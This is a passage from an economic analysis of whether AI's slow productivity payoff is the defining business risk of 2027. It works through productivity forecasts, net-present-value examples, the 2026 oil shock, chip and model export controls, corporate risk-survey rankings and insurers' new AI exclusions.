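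Employers' announcements are weak evidence as well. Mihov thinks AI is an excuse for technology companies that hired too many people during and after the pandemic. He also notes that hospitals want more radiologists, even though AI can now read scans, because each radiologist can handle many more images.

### How large the national gain could become

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu published a much-quoted forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated the gain in TFP over ten years with a short formula:

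TFP gain ≈ share of the economy in affected tasks × average cost saving

Acemoglu drew on earlier research estimating that AI could help with tasks making up about 20% of the economy, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of the economy. He averaged two experiments to estimate the saving in labour costs on these tasks. The customer support study found a 14% gain and a study of writing tasks found a 40% gain, which average to 27%. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

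Both studies tested AI tools from early 2023 or before, so Acemoglu's 27% labour saving now looks too low. In an illustrative case from McKinsey, AI that assisted call-centre staff cut the time to resolve a problem by 5% to 10%, while a process redesigned around AI agents cut it by 60% to 90%. Doubling Acemoglu's figure to 54% is reasonable for work that agents can mostly finish alone.

The 23% share is harder to update. It came from a study of image recognition, which had high set-up costs, and general-purpose models should be cheaper to introduce. But the best agent in the Remote Labor Index matched professionals on fewer than a sixth of freelance projects, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task. The share has probably risen but is unlikely to be near 100%.

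| Assumptions | Share of economy | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| AI pays for twice as many tasks | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| The labour saving also doubles | 9.2% | 28.8% | 2.6% |
| AI pays for every task it can help with | 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% |

The 20% may be too low, since researchers judged which tasks AI could help with before agents existed. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research. Carollo and colleagues think AI already speeds up research, citing its use in studying proteins and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Such discoveries could eventually matter more than cheaper office work, but probably not by 2027.

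Furman's rough estimate for the period since 2019 is already three-quarters of the 0.66% gain that Acemoglu forecast for a decade. Furman's figure includes gains from extra equipment and Acemoglu's does not, but 0.66% now looks more like a lower bound than a central forecast.

Deutsche Bank uses a much higher figure. According to *德银全球展望* (葛, 2026), the bank cites a common academic expectation that AI will eventually add 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points a year to TFP in advanced economies, or about 5% to 8% over a decade. Getting that result from Acemoglu's formula requires roughly the inputs in the last row of the table. The bank thinks the full effect is more likely to appear in national data in 2028 than in 2027.

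## How geopolitics and energy costs shorten the time to earn a return

War and expensive energy made it costlier to wait for a return in 2026, mainly by pushing up interest rates. The effect is large enough to rule out an AI project that was barely worth doing, but too small to explain why so many companies see no return. It still matters because gains from AI arrive slowly; Gallagher's respondents, for example, expected to wait more than two years.

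Several things can shorten the time a company has to earn a return on AI. If lenders and shareholders demand a higher return, money that arrives in five years is worth less today. If electricity, chips or cloud services cost more, the company gains less each year. A government can cut off access to a model or chip the company relies on. And a board can lose patience and cancel a project that would have paid off a year later.

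Rosanes's summary does not specify which of these Marsh means. His regional article mentions energy-driven inflation, which comes closest to rising costs. Elsewhere in 2026, Marsh discussed higher interest rates, government scrutiny of data centres and short-term planning, but as risks to investment and trade in general.

### A $9 million example

Net present value (NPV) is the value today of a project's future receipts, minus its cost. Later receipts are worth less because the company has to finance the project while it waits. At a yearly rate of 6%, $4 million received in three years is worth $4 million ÷ 1.06³ today, or about $3.4 million.

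Suppose a company spends $9 million on AI now and gains $4 million in each of years three, four and five.

| Conditions | Value today of the gains | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 6% rate, gains on schedule | $9.5m | $0.5m |
| 10% rate, gains on schedule | $8.2m | −$0.8m |
| 6% rate, all gains one year late | $9.0m | About zero |
| 6% rate, running costs $0.2m a year higher in years three to five | $9.0m | About zero |

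The project breaks even at a rate of about 7.5%, so an increase of 1.5 percentage points lowers its value roughly as much as a year's delay. A better project, one that gained $6 million in each of the three years, would still be worth $3.3 million at 10%. A narrower window therefore mostly threatens projects with thin margins, but there may be many of those if most companies gain as little from AI as surveys suggest.

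Marsh's geopolitical risk analyst, Coppock (2026), used the same method in a June presentation in Cambridge. He cited S&P Global's estimates of country risk premiums, the extra return investors demand for investing in a riskier country. The premium was 6.3 percentage points for Ghana, 2.9 for Brazil and 1.8 for Indonesia. With political risk insurance, which covers losses such as confiscation and war damage, Indonesia's premium fell to about 1.05 points.

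Adding Indonesia's premium to the 6% rate would turn the example's gain of $0.5 million into a loss of about $0.1 million. With the insurance, the project would gain about $0.15 million before the cost of the insurance. Marsh arranges such insurance, so it has a reason to present the comparison. Country risk premiums matter for a data centre or factory in a risky country, but much less for a London broker that buys AI software for its own staff.

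### The energy shock of 2026

The United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry oil and gas out of the Gulf. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, rose from $59.96 a barrel on 7 January to $118.35 on 31 March, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026). In April, Gourinchas (2026), chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), wrote in *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities* that the conflict had halted the world economy's momentum.

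By 25 June oil had returned to its pre-war price, The Straits Times' *Oil back to pre-war levels, as US reassures Gulf allies* (2026) reported, because ships were using the strait again and Washington had a preliminary deal with Iran. But both sides stepped up their attacks over the summer, and the fighting widened in Yemen. Brent crude was $117.64 on 30 October, up 61% in four months, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 13.63% This Month* (2026). It fell by almost a fifth in November, to about $96.

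The supply problem remains. AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026) reports seven incidents involving ships around Hormuz in the last full week of November, up from four the week before. Oil exports from the Gulf were rising but still weak. This is close to Coppock's main scenario in June, a marginal recovery in shipping with no clear resolution.

For an AI project that pays off in three to five years, today's oil price matters less than the price then. Coppock's slides also showed oil futures in record "backwardation", meaning buyers paid far more for immediate delivery than for later delivery. Futures prices are poor forecasts, but they suggest that traders did not expect the shortage to last for the life of such a project.

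### From oil to interest rates

Expensive energy raises prices across the economy, and central banks respond by raising interest rates. In its December outlook, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) projects inflation of 3.9% in the G20 for 2026, up from 3.4% in 2025. It expects 3.7% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

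Marsh notes in its outlook for investors that many central banks have already raised rates. Yields on ten-year US government bonds are close to their highest in two decades, and those on long-dated British bonds are close to their highest since 1998. Companies usually pay more than governments to borrow, so their costs tend to rise with these yields. However, Marsh thinks markets expect too many further rate increases in most countries. If so, the cost of capital has already had most of its effect and would not shorten the time to earn a return on AI much further in 2027.

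Higher rates reduce a project's value less if its gains also rise with inflation. Suppose inflation adds half a percentage point to the company's rate, about as much as G20 inflation rose in 2026. The project's value falls by a third, from $0.52 million to $0.34 million, if its gains stay at $4 million a year, but it falls by almost nothing if the gains also grow half a point faster. Gains from AI are often saved working time, which is worth more when wages rise. Marsh expects tepid US wage growth, so many US companies may face the higher rate without a matching increase in savings.

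The world economy has coped well so far. The OECD expects it to grow by 3.2% in 2026, 0.3 points more than it forecast in September, and by 3.3% in 2027. But it warns that buffers are "now wearing thin". Households have spent their savings, governments have added to their debts, and energy stocks have shrunk. The US strategic oil reserve is at its lowest since August 1982. A second shock in 2027 could therefore do more harm than the first, which is probably the best argument for Marsh's concern about timing.

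### The cost of running AI

Oil prices have little effect on the cost of running AI, because data centres use electricity and most large economies generate little of it from oil. Gas prices matter more, and Marsh expects high ones to keep inflation up in the euro area and Britain, where gas plants often set the price of electricity.

Even a large rise in electricity prices should add little to most customers' bills. If electricity made up a tenth of the cost of an AI service and its price rose by 30%, the supplier's costs would rise by 3%. If the supplier passed this on, a company that pays $1 million a year for AI would pay about $30,000 more. In the $9 million example, the AI bill would have to rise by more than a fifth to cancel the gain. Companies that run their own data centres, or pay for agents that work around the clock, could lose more.

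### Why Asia-Pacific importers face more pressure

Most of the oil that leaves the Gulf goes to Asia. In the World Economic Forum's *Powering growth in the new economy*, Atul Arya, chief energy strategist at S&P Global Energy, calls the closure of Hormuz the largest disruption to energy supplies since the Second World War and says Asia has suffered most. Emerging economies there have little oil and gas of their own and less money to soften the effects. A government that spends more on fuel subsidies has less for other things. Importers also need more dollars to pay for the same amount of oil, which can weaken the local currency and raise the price of other imports, including AI services priced in dollars.

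Insurers use little energy, but inflation raises the cost of their claims. An insurer sets a premium before it knows what repairs will cost. Suppose it collects $100 million and expects $70 million in claims and $25 million in expenses, which leaves a profit of $5 million. If inflation pushes claims 4% above that estimate, they cost $72.8 million and the profit falls to $2.2 million. The insurer may then struggle to fund an AI project that earns nothing for three years. This is one plausible reading of the "narrowing" in Rosanes's regional article.

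The pressure varies widely within the region. Marsh expects Taiwan and South Korea to keep outperforming other emerging economies because the AI boom increases demand for their technology exports. It also expects Japan to grow faster than its trend. These countries import most of their energy, but they sell the equipment that other countries buy for AI. Energy importers without such an industry face higher fuel bills and get little of the extra income.

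### Access to models, chips and memory

Governments can also shorten the time companies have to earn a return by restricting the technology. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

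For most companies that had built their work around those two models, the 19-day withdrawal was an inconvenience. In the $9 million example, if every gain arrived 19 days late, the project would lose about $29,000 in value. The larger problem is uncertainty about the next withdrawal, which might last longer. A company can reduce that risk by testing its processes on a second supplier's model, but this costs money and makes it harder to tailor the work to one model.

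A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule mainly affects Chinese AI developers and the overseas data centres that rent them capacity. Citing unnamed sources, *The Business Times* reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access to these chips entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

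Elsewhere, the rule would mostly affect companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They would keep the versions they have already downloaded, but improvements might come more slowly. An American or European insurer that buys its AI from OpenAI or Anthropic should see almost no direct effect.

The shortage of memory chips affects far more companies. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and shipments of personal computers to fall by about 14%. Companies that run AI on their own machines face the largest increase, but any company replacing its staff's laptops and phones will probably pay more. However, AI demand is the main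 cause of the shortage, so the shortage is weak evidence that geopolitics is reducing the time companies have to earn a return.

### Decision paralysis

In March, Marsh had warned of a different problem, that companies might respond to upheaval by putting off decisions. According to *Marsh Warns of Decision Paralysis Amid Geopolitical Shift* (2026), Marsh's Political Risk Report found that business leaders expect the global order to change fundamentally by 2035 but spend most of their planning time on short-term volatility. More than 80% of S&P 500 companies cited uncertainty as a factor in their financial performance in 2025. Few executives saw geopolitics as a source of opportunity.

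The report describes several pressures that could also affect AI projects. In 2025, US tariffs reached their highest level since the 1930s. High public debt could push central banks to put the government's finances ahead of controlling inflation, which might raise companies' borrowing costs. The number of countries that screen foreign investment has more than doubled since 2015, and governments increasingly treat data centres and cloud services as matters of national security. A company that stores its data with a foreign cloud provider might therefore have to move the data and delay the AI project that uses it.

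Marsh finished its *Political risk report 2026* before the war with Iran, according to a note on the report. Marsh's worry about paralysis was therefore based on tariffs, debt and older conflicts, and the energy shock has presumably strengthened it.

How much paralysis costs a company depends on whether it has already paid for AI. If the company in the example postpones the whole project by a year, it postpones the $9 million cost too, and loses only about $29,000 in value. If it spends the money and then puts off the reorganisation that would produce the gains, it loses more than $500,000. Companies that have already bought AI but not changed how they work face this larger kind of loss.

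Along with its call to expand, Marsh recommended credit and political risk insurance, which it sells. That call is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the November warning. A company that believed it was running out of time to earn a return might cancel any project that would take long to produce one, which is the short-term thinking Marsh criticised in March.

Companies can be impatient for returns for reasons other than geopolitics. Lisay (2026), in *Soft market will punish carriers whose AI strategy stopped at cost-cutting*, reports that the consultancy West Monroe and the software company SAS both say insurers must show returns on AI in 2027 because falling insurance prices are squeezing margins, though both firms sell services or software to insurers that want better results. War and inflation tend to push insurance prices up by making claims more expensive, so the biggest pressure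 on insurers to show returns quickly may come from competition.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

Companies can benefit from waiting because AI is improving quickly, even though a narrowing window suggests they should move fast. The price of a given AI capability has tended to fall quickly, and new models can do work that older ones could not. For example, the best average score on Epoch AI's tests rose by 17 points between October and November 2026. A company that designed its process around the October models may have built checks it no longer needs.

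Suppose that $2 million of the $9 million pays for AI software and computing, and that the price of these halves within a year. A company that waits a year would spend $8 million instead of $9 million, and the project would be worth $1.4 million today, almost three times as much as if the company had started immediately. But if rivals used that year to win customers and the company's gains were 10% lower, the advantage of waiting would almost disappear.

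The other $7 million, for training and work redesign, would not get cheaper in the same way. Staff also learn by using AI, so waiting delays that learning. A sensible compromise is to start with the parts that stay useful whichever model the company uses, such as organizing its data and measuring how long its work takes, and to avoid long software contracts.

Geopolitical strain may even speed up investment. *CEOs Convert Disruption Into Competitive Advantage*, a 2026 survey of 415 chief executives by Marsh's own think tank, the Oliver Wyman Forum, reported that AI use was fuelling a surge in deal-making despite constant volatility. Their companies are worth roughly a tenth of the global stock market, so they have more cash and cheaper credit than most. Marsh also tells investors that rivalry between countries is redirecting capital towards "strategic capacity", including the energy and chips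 that AI needs.

AI spending did not collapse during the energy shock. The OECD says the investment boom supported growth in 2026, and in September the IMF described energy and AI as pulling the world economy in opposite directions, according to the *Irish Examiner*'s *IMF: World has weathered energy shock due to Middle East war better than expected*. Much of the spending came from companies that build data centres, and they may keep investing even when their customers have less time to earn a return. But AI use among US businesses also kept rising. If war and high rates had sharply shortened that time for ordinary companies, fewer of them should have been starting to use AI.

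The OECD also attributes the slow payoff to limited use of AI. It reports that less than 10% of people use AI every day and that most companies with AI have not yet reorganised their processes around it. It estimates that wider and more intensive use by companies could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Lower interest rates would give those companies more time to earn a return, but they would still have to reorganise their processes.

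## Whether this is the defining business risk of 2027

In 2027, more companies will probably fail to earn a return on AI than will suffer a serious cyberattack or lose a supplier to war. Most of them will lose much less than the companies hit by those events, so the AI productivity gap is easier to defend as the year's most common business risk than as its most dangerous. None of the main risk surveys ranks it first, but they asked different questions and collected responses in 2025.

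### How risk managers compare risks

Risk managers usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, which is the size of the loss. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. The table does this for an imaginary company that earns $50 million a year and has just spent $9 million on AI. All figures are illustrative.

| Risk | Chance in 2027 | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI project earns nothing | 50% | $9m | $4.5m |
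| A serious cyberattack | 5% | $60m | $3m |
| War cuts off a key supplier | 2% | $100m | $2m |

The AI project has the highest expected loss, but its failure would cost the company only about two months' profit, while the cyberattack would cost more than a year's profit. A board can reasonably worry more about the attack, since a company can absorb many small losses but might not survive a large one.

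Few companies do this calculation. Aon's *A New Era of Converging Risks and Accelerating Disruption* (2025), a survey by one of Marsh's main competitors, found that only 14% of respondents quantify their exposure to the ten leading risks. The others presumably rely on judgement, which may give too little weight to common, gradual losses. Aon's respondents reported losses from absenteeism more often than from any other risk, yet they ranked it 39th. They ranked cyberattacks first, although these were not among the ten most frequent causes of loss.

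That ranking may still be sensible, because a day of absence costs far less than a data breach. But the cost of AI that doesn't pay off builds up slowly, like the cost of absenteeism, and seldom threatens the company, so risk surveys could easily underrate it.

### What a company can lose

A company that gets nothing from AI loses what it spent, but it can limit that loss by cancelling the project. It can't limit its losses that way if a rival uses AI better and takes its customers. Aon's respondents ranked "increasing competition" tenth in 2023 and fifth in 2025, and they expect it to be third by 2028. Companies that have spent almost nothing on AI can also lose customers to such rivals. They may need to spend more, while a company worried about waste would spend less.

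Another danger is cutting jobs before the savings exist. If a company dismisses 50 people who each cost $100,000 a year, pays them $2.5 million in severance, and then finds that AI can do only a fifth of their work, it has to hire 40 people again. It has then paid $2.5 million to save $1 million a year, before the cost of recruitment and delays. In Marsh's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), 99% of executives expected AI to lead to at least some job cuts within two years, but only 32% thought their workforce could combine human and machine abilities in the best way. Some of these executives are probably counting on savings that their companies can't yet make. Leaving posts empty when people resign, as Sellers reported that Marsh does, cuts jobs more slowly but is easier to stop if AI saves less work than expected.

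Shareholders can lose much more than a company spends on AI. If a company earns $100 million a year and investors value it at 30 times earnings because they expect gains from AI, it is worth $3 billion. If they lose confidence in those gains and value it at 20 times earnings, its value falls by $1 billion even though its profit hasn't changed.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* describes a larger version of this. It cites estimates that worldwide spending on AI would rise from $1.5 trillion in 2025 to $2 trillion in 2026, and warns that an asset bubble could burst if investors come to doubt that the spending will pay off. Debt now funds more of the spending, so lenders would share the losses. Marsh also tells investors that the concentration of value in leading AI companies can expose them to "a sharp correction". Such a crash would hurt even companies that had never bought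 AI, because consumers would spend less and credit would be harder to get. It could well define 2027, but it differs from the risk in Rosanes's summary, which is that companies use AI and cannot find a payoff.

Insurance seldom covers a disappointing investment. Insurers prefer accidental, verifiable losses, and a policy that paid whenever a project earned too little would encourage companies to take bad risks. Political risk insurance might pay if a government seized a data centre, but not if the data centre had too few customers. A few specialist policies cover an AI model that performs worse than promised, but a model can perform as promised and still earn nothing, for example because the next step in the process is too slow.

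### What the other rankings asked

The World Economic Forum, not Marsh, produces the *Global Risks Report* and its rankings. Marsh was a partner on earlier editions and is on the report's advisory board, according to Marsh's *Global business challenged by rapid emergence of a new age of competition* (2026).

The Forum asked more than 1,300 experts to choose the risk most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026. Eighteen percent chose geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against other countries), and 14% chose armed conflict between states. Harm from AI came eighth with 4%. When the experts rated the severity of each risk over longer periods, harm from AI ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten.

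This is weak evidence against Marsh's claim because the Forum defines a global risk as one that would harm a significant proportion of the world's output, population or natural resources. Even a large number of failed software projects would not meet that definition. The Forum's AI category mainly covers lost jobs, false information and military accidents. The closest item to AI investments failing to pay off is the bursting of an asset bubble, which rose seven places to 18th in the two-year ranking.

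The Forum also surveys about 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies. They chose the five biggest threats to their country over the next two years, according to the World Economic Forum's *G20 Top Risk Concerns 2025* (2025). Marsh McLennan's *Societal and technological threats rise on G20 business leaders' risk agendas* (2025) reports that concerns in G20 economies included recession, inflation, weak public services, a lack of economic opportunity and false information. An executive whose own company had wasted millions on AI would have had little reason to mention it, because the question was about the country.

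The insurer Allianz (2026) asked a question closer to Marsh's. For its annual Risk Barometer, it asked 3,338 risk specialists, including customers, brokers and its own staff, to name up to three leading risks for an industry they knew well. Insurance Business' *AI vaults to second-biggest business threat in Allianz Risk Barometer* reports that cyber incidents came first with 42% and AI second with 32%, ahead of business interruption with 29%. AI had ranked tenth a year earlier.

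Allianz includes "implementation challenges" in its AI risk category and warns that companies stuck in pilot projects may spend more without getting any value, which is close to the AI productivity gap. But the category also covers liability and false information, so it is unclear how many of the 32% were thinking of a lack of returns. More respondents thought AI brought their industry mainly benefits (44%) than mainly risks (19%).

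| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they were asked to name | First place | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 1,300 experts, August and September 2025 | The likeliest global crisis of 2026 | Geoeconomic confrontation | 8th |
| Allianz | 3,338 risk specialists, October and November 2025 | The main risks to an industry in 2026 | Cyber incidents | 2nd |
| Aon | 2,941 decision makers, April to June 2025 | The main risks to their organisation by 2028 | Cyberattacks | 8th |

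All three surveys took place before the war with Iran and the energy shock that followed, so geopolitical risks might rank higher now. Companies have also had another year to spend money on AI and look for a return. Aon runs its survey only every two years, according to Carrier Management. None of the three surveys included a question specifically about 2027.

Two statements from November 2026 are more recent but narrower. *AM Best identifies three forces shaping insurance in 2027* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Greg Carter of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, pointed to cyberattacks like those that recently hit European supermarkets. Carter was describing what could shape insurers' results, and insurers cover their clients' losses from cyberattacks but not from unproductive software. *Geopolitics tops life sciences' economic risk list, Willis says* (Cueto, 2026) reports that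 the broker Willis put geopolitical "lock-out", or losing access to markets, first among five economic risks for life sciences companies in 2026 and 2027. A drug maker is hurt more when it can't sell in a large country than when its AI assistant saves too little time.

Marsh's emphasis has also varied. Andrew George, who heads its specialty insurance business, wrote in January that returns on ambitious AI projects "remain uncertain", but he treated this as one of several technology risks, alongside cyberattacks and fragile infrastructure (George (2026), in *How can businesses navigate technology risks and opportunities in a competitive age?*). In March, Marsh's warnings centred on geopolitics, and in April its People Risks study put poor understanding of cyber threats first. These publications had different subjects, so they don't contradict the November claim, but nothing in them suggests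 that Marsh had long considered the AI productivity gap the main risk to business.

### When AI works and does harm

An AI system can earn a good return and still be dangerous. An insurer that uses AI to decide claims in seconds cuts its costs at once, but if the system unfairly refuses some customers, the lawsuits may not arrive for two years. Allianz's respondents mentioned errors that spread through automated work, liability for harmful results, and damage to a company's reputation. The law firm CMS reports that one in five insurance professionals had seen a client suffer a loss or make a claim because of AI in the past year. The share of clients affected may be much smaller, since a broker with hundreds of clients needs only one case to answer yes.

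Security incidents can be worse. A company that gives AI agents broad access to its systems could lose its own data or be held responsible for damage to someone else's systems.

Criminals can use AI too. Microsoft, OpenAI, Alphabet, Anthropic and Amazon warned in a joint letter that cyberattacks would become "more widespread and sophisticated" within months, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tech giants call for collective cyber defence action, and other cybersecurity news* (2026). These companies sell AI for cyber defence, but their warning is consistent with the surveys, which rank cyber risk highly. A company can suffer such an attack whether or not it uses AI.

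Insurers have started to exclude some of these losses. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. *AI Insurance Is a Risk Officer's Nightmare* (Green, 2026) reports that more than 60 groups of insurers have filed to adopt some form of AI exclusion. The broadest exclusions are in policies that protect directors and professionals. Berkley, for example, removed cover for claims against directors that involve the use, development or deployment of AI. Cyber insurance has changed less, and many insurers still cover deepfake fraud.

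Nobody yet knows how many companies will lose cover, because many policies renew on 1 January 2027. Some companies may not notice that they have lost it. Erike Young, who helps run a risk-sharing body for public agencies in California, told Green that technology teams usually introduce AI without going through risk managers, and that most executives would learn of an exclusion only from their broker.

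Pressure to show a return can make all of this worse, because managers can raise the gain by cutting back on checking. The imaginary company with a $100 million payroll lost 30% of its saved time to checking and correction, and gained $0.5 million after costs. If a manager halved the checking, the gain would rise to $1.25 million.

Suppose the lighter checks also raised the chance of a $20 million lawsuit by five percentage points a year. The expected cost would be $1 million a year, more than the extra $0.75 million. But in 19 years out of 20 that lawsuit would not happen, and the manager would appear to have closed the productivity gap. If the company's insurance policy excluded AI claims, the company would have to pay the $20 million itself in the year the lawsuit did happen.

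Aon warns that the rush to deploy untested AI is already creating weaknesses, including data breaches. Guarding against these threats also costs money. Nearly half of Allianz's respondents called the investment needed to handle threats from AI and cyberattacks moderate, and another 43% called it high. A company that double-checks everything will be safer but may never earn a return on AI. Boards therefore need to consider the missing return and the possible harm together, because fixing one can easily make the other worse.

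### Why insurers feel the pressure more

Falling insurance prices give insurers a particular reason to worry in 2027. If competition cut the premiums of the insurer in the earlier example by 5%, from $100 million to $95 million, and its claims stayed the same, its $5 million profit would disappear.

To restore that profit, AI would have to cut either the insurer's $25 million of expenses by a fifth or its $70 million of claims by about 7%. The insurer might reduce claims by choosing its risks better or preventing losses. This is probably why West Monroe and SAS, whose outlooks Lisay describes, warn that AI strategies limited to cost-cutting will fail in 2027. Deloitte similarly expects property and casualty insurers to gain an advantage from smarter risk selection and prevention.

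Lower expenses show up within months, though. An insurer that chooses risks better may wait years for proof, especially in liability insurance, where claims arrive late. So the returns that could help insurers most are among the hardest to demonstrate by the end of 2027. An insurer under pressure from shareholders may cut staff because that saving is visible.

The same fall in prices lowers costs for companies that buy insurance. That makes the AI productivity gap a more serious risk for insurers than for most of their customers, and Rosanes's regional article was about insurers.

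### Whether redesigning work raises returns

Marsh's main advice is to redesign work and train staff. In *Global Talent Trends 2026*, 63% of executives named redesigning work around AI and automation as the "people initiative" that would bring the greatest return, and 57% named better analysis of workforce data. These shares add up to 120%, so executives could evidently choose more than one answer, and the 63% is not the share who put redesign first.

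The list also contained only staff measures, so executives did not compare work redesign with buying better AI or using it for different tasks. The 825 executives, who answered in September and October 2025, were predicting a return rather than reporting one. HR leaders, who would have to organise much of the redesign, did not rank it among their top three priorities for 2026.

Marsh also found that 76% of executives who saw their HR department as having an embedded strategic role called their business resilient, compared with 62% of executives overall. But that group was only 8% of executives, or about 66 people, and successful companies may have more money for HR.

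According to Insurance Journal, Ravin Jesuthasan of Mercer says the organisations pulling ahead are those that redesign work, train people and address their anxiety about AI. He may be right, but the article gives no results for companies that did this or for similar companies that did none of it.

Evidence beyond surveys is mostly indirect. In the 1990s, productivity rose at retailers and other businesses that had reorganised around computers, though the best-run companies may have been the most likely to reorganise. O'Hanlon reported that McGill got better results the second time, but this may be due as much to newer models as to changed processes. The much larger gains McKinsey described from a redesigned call centre came from an illustrative case.

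The controlled studies of AI can't settle how much redesigning jobs helps, because they tested the tool and left the job mostly unchanged. They do show that redesign isn't always necessary, since customer support agents worked faster with just an AI assistant. Redesign should matter more where AI speeds up one step and work then waits at the next, as in the claims department whose approvals couldn't keep up with its drafts. Speeding up the slower step would let more work get finished, but how many companies are in that position is unknown.

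In Allianz's late-2025 survey, 49% of respondents said their company was already responding to automation with education and retraining, and 45% said it was looking to reshape roles. By the following summer, McKinsey's survey still showed no rise in the share of organisations reporting any effect on profit from AI. This is only a mild reason to doubt that redesigning work pays off, because the two surveys covered different people and a redesign can take more than a few months to raise profit.

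Measuring results has the clearest benefit, because it is useful even when AI fails. If the company with the $9 million project spent the money in three equal stages and measured the results after each, it could stop after a failed first stage and lose $3 million instead of $9 million. This works only if any gains would be large enough to detect. A company where AI affects 1% of output would learn little from its accounts and would do better to time individual tasks.

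### Marsh's interest in the claim

Marsh sells the advice on AI, work redesign and staff benefits that it says companies need. It can't sell much insurance against AI investments that don't pay off, so warning about this risk helps its consultants more than its brokers.

This interest does not make the claim false. Allianz sells cyber insurance and Aon arranges it, and both of their surveys put cyber risk first, yet cyberattacks are a real danger. Evidence from people with less to gain supports the claim about the payoff, since 89% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity. There is no such evidence for the ranking. Allianz's list is the only one here that puts AI near the top, and its AI entry combines the missing return with several kinds of harm.
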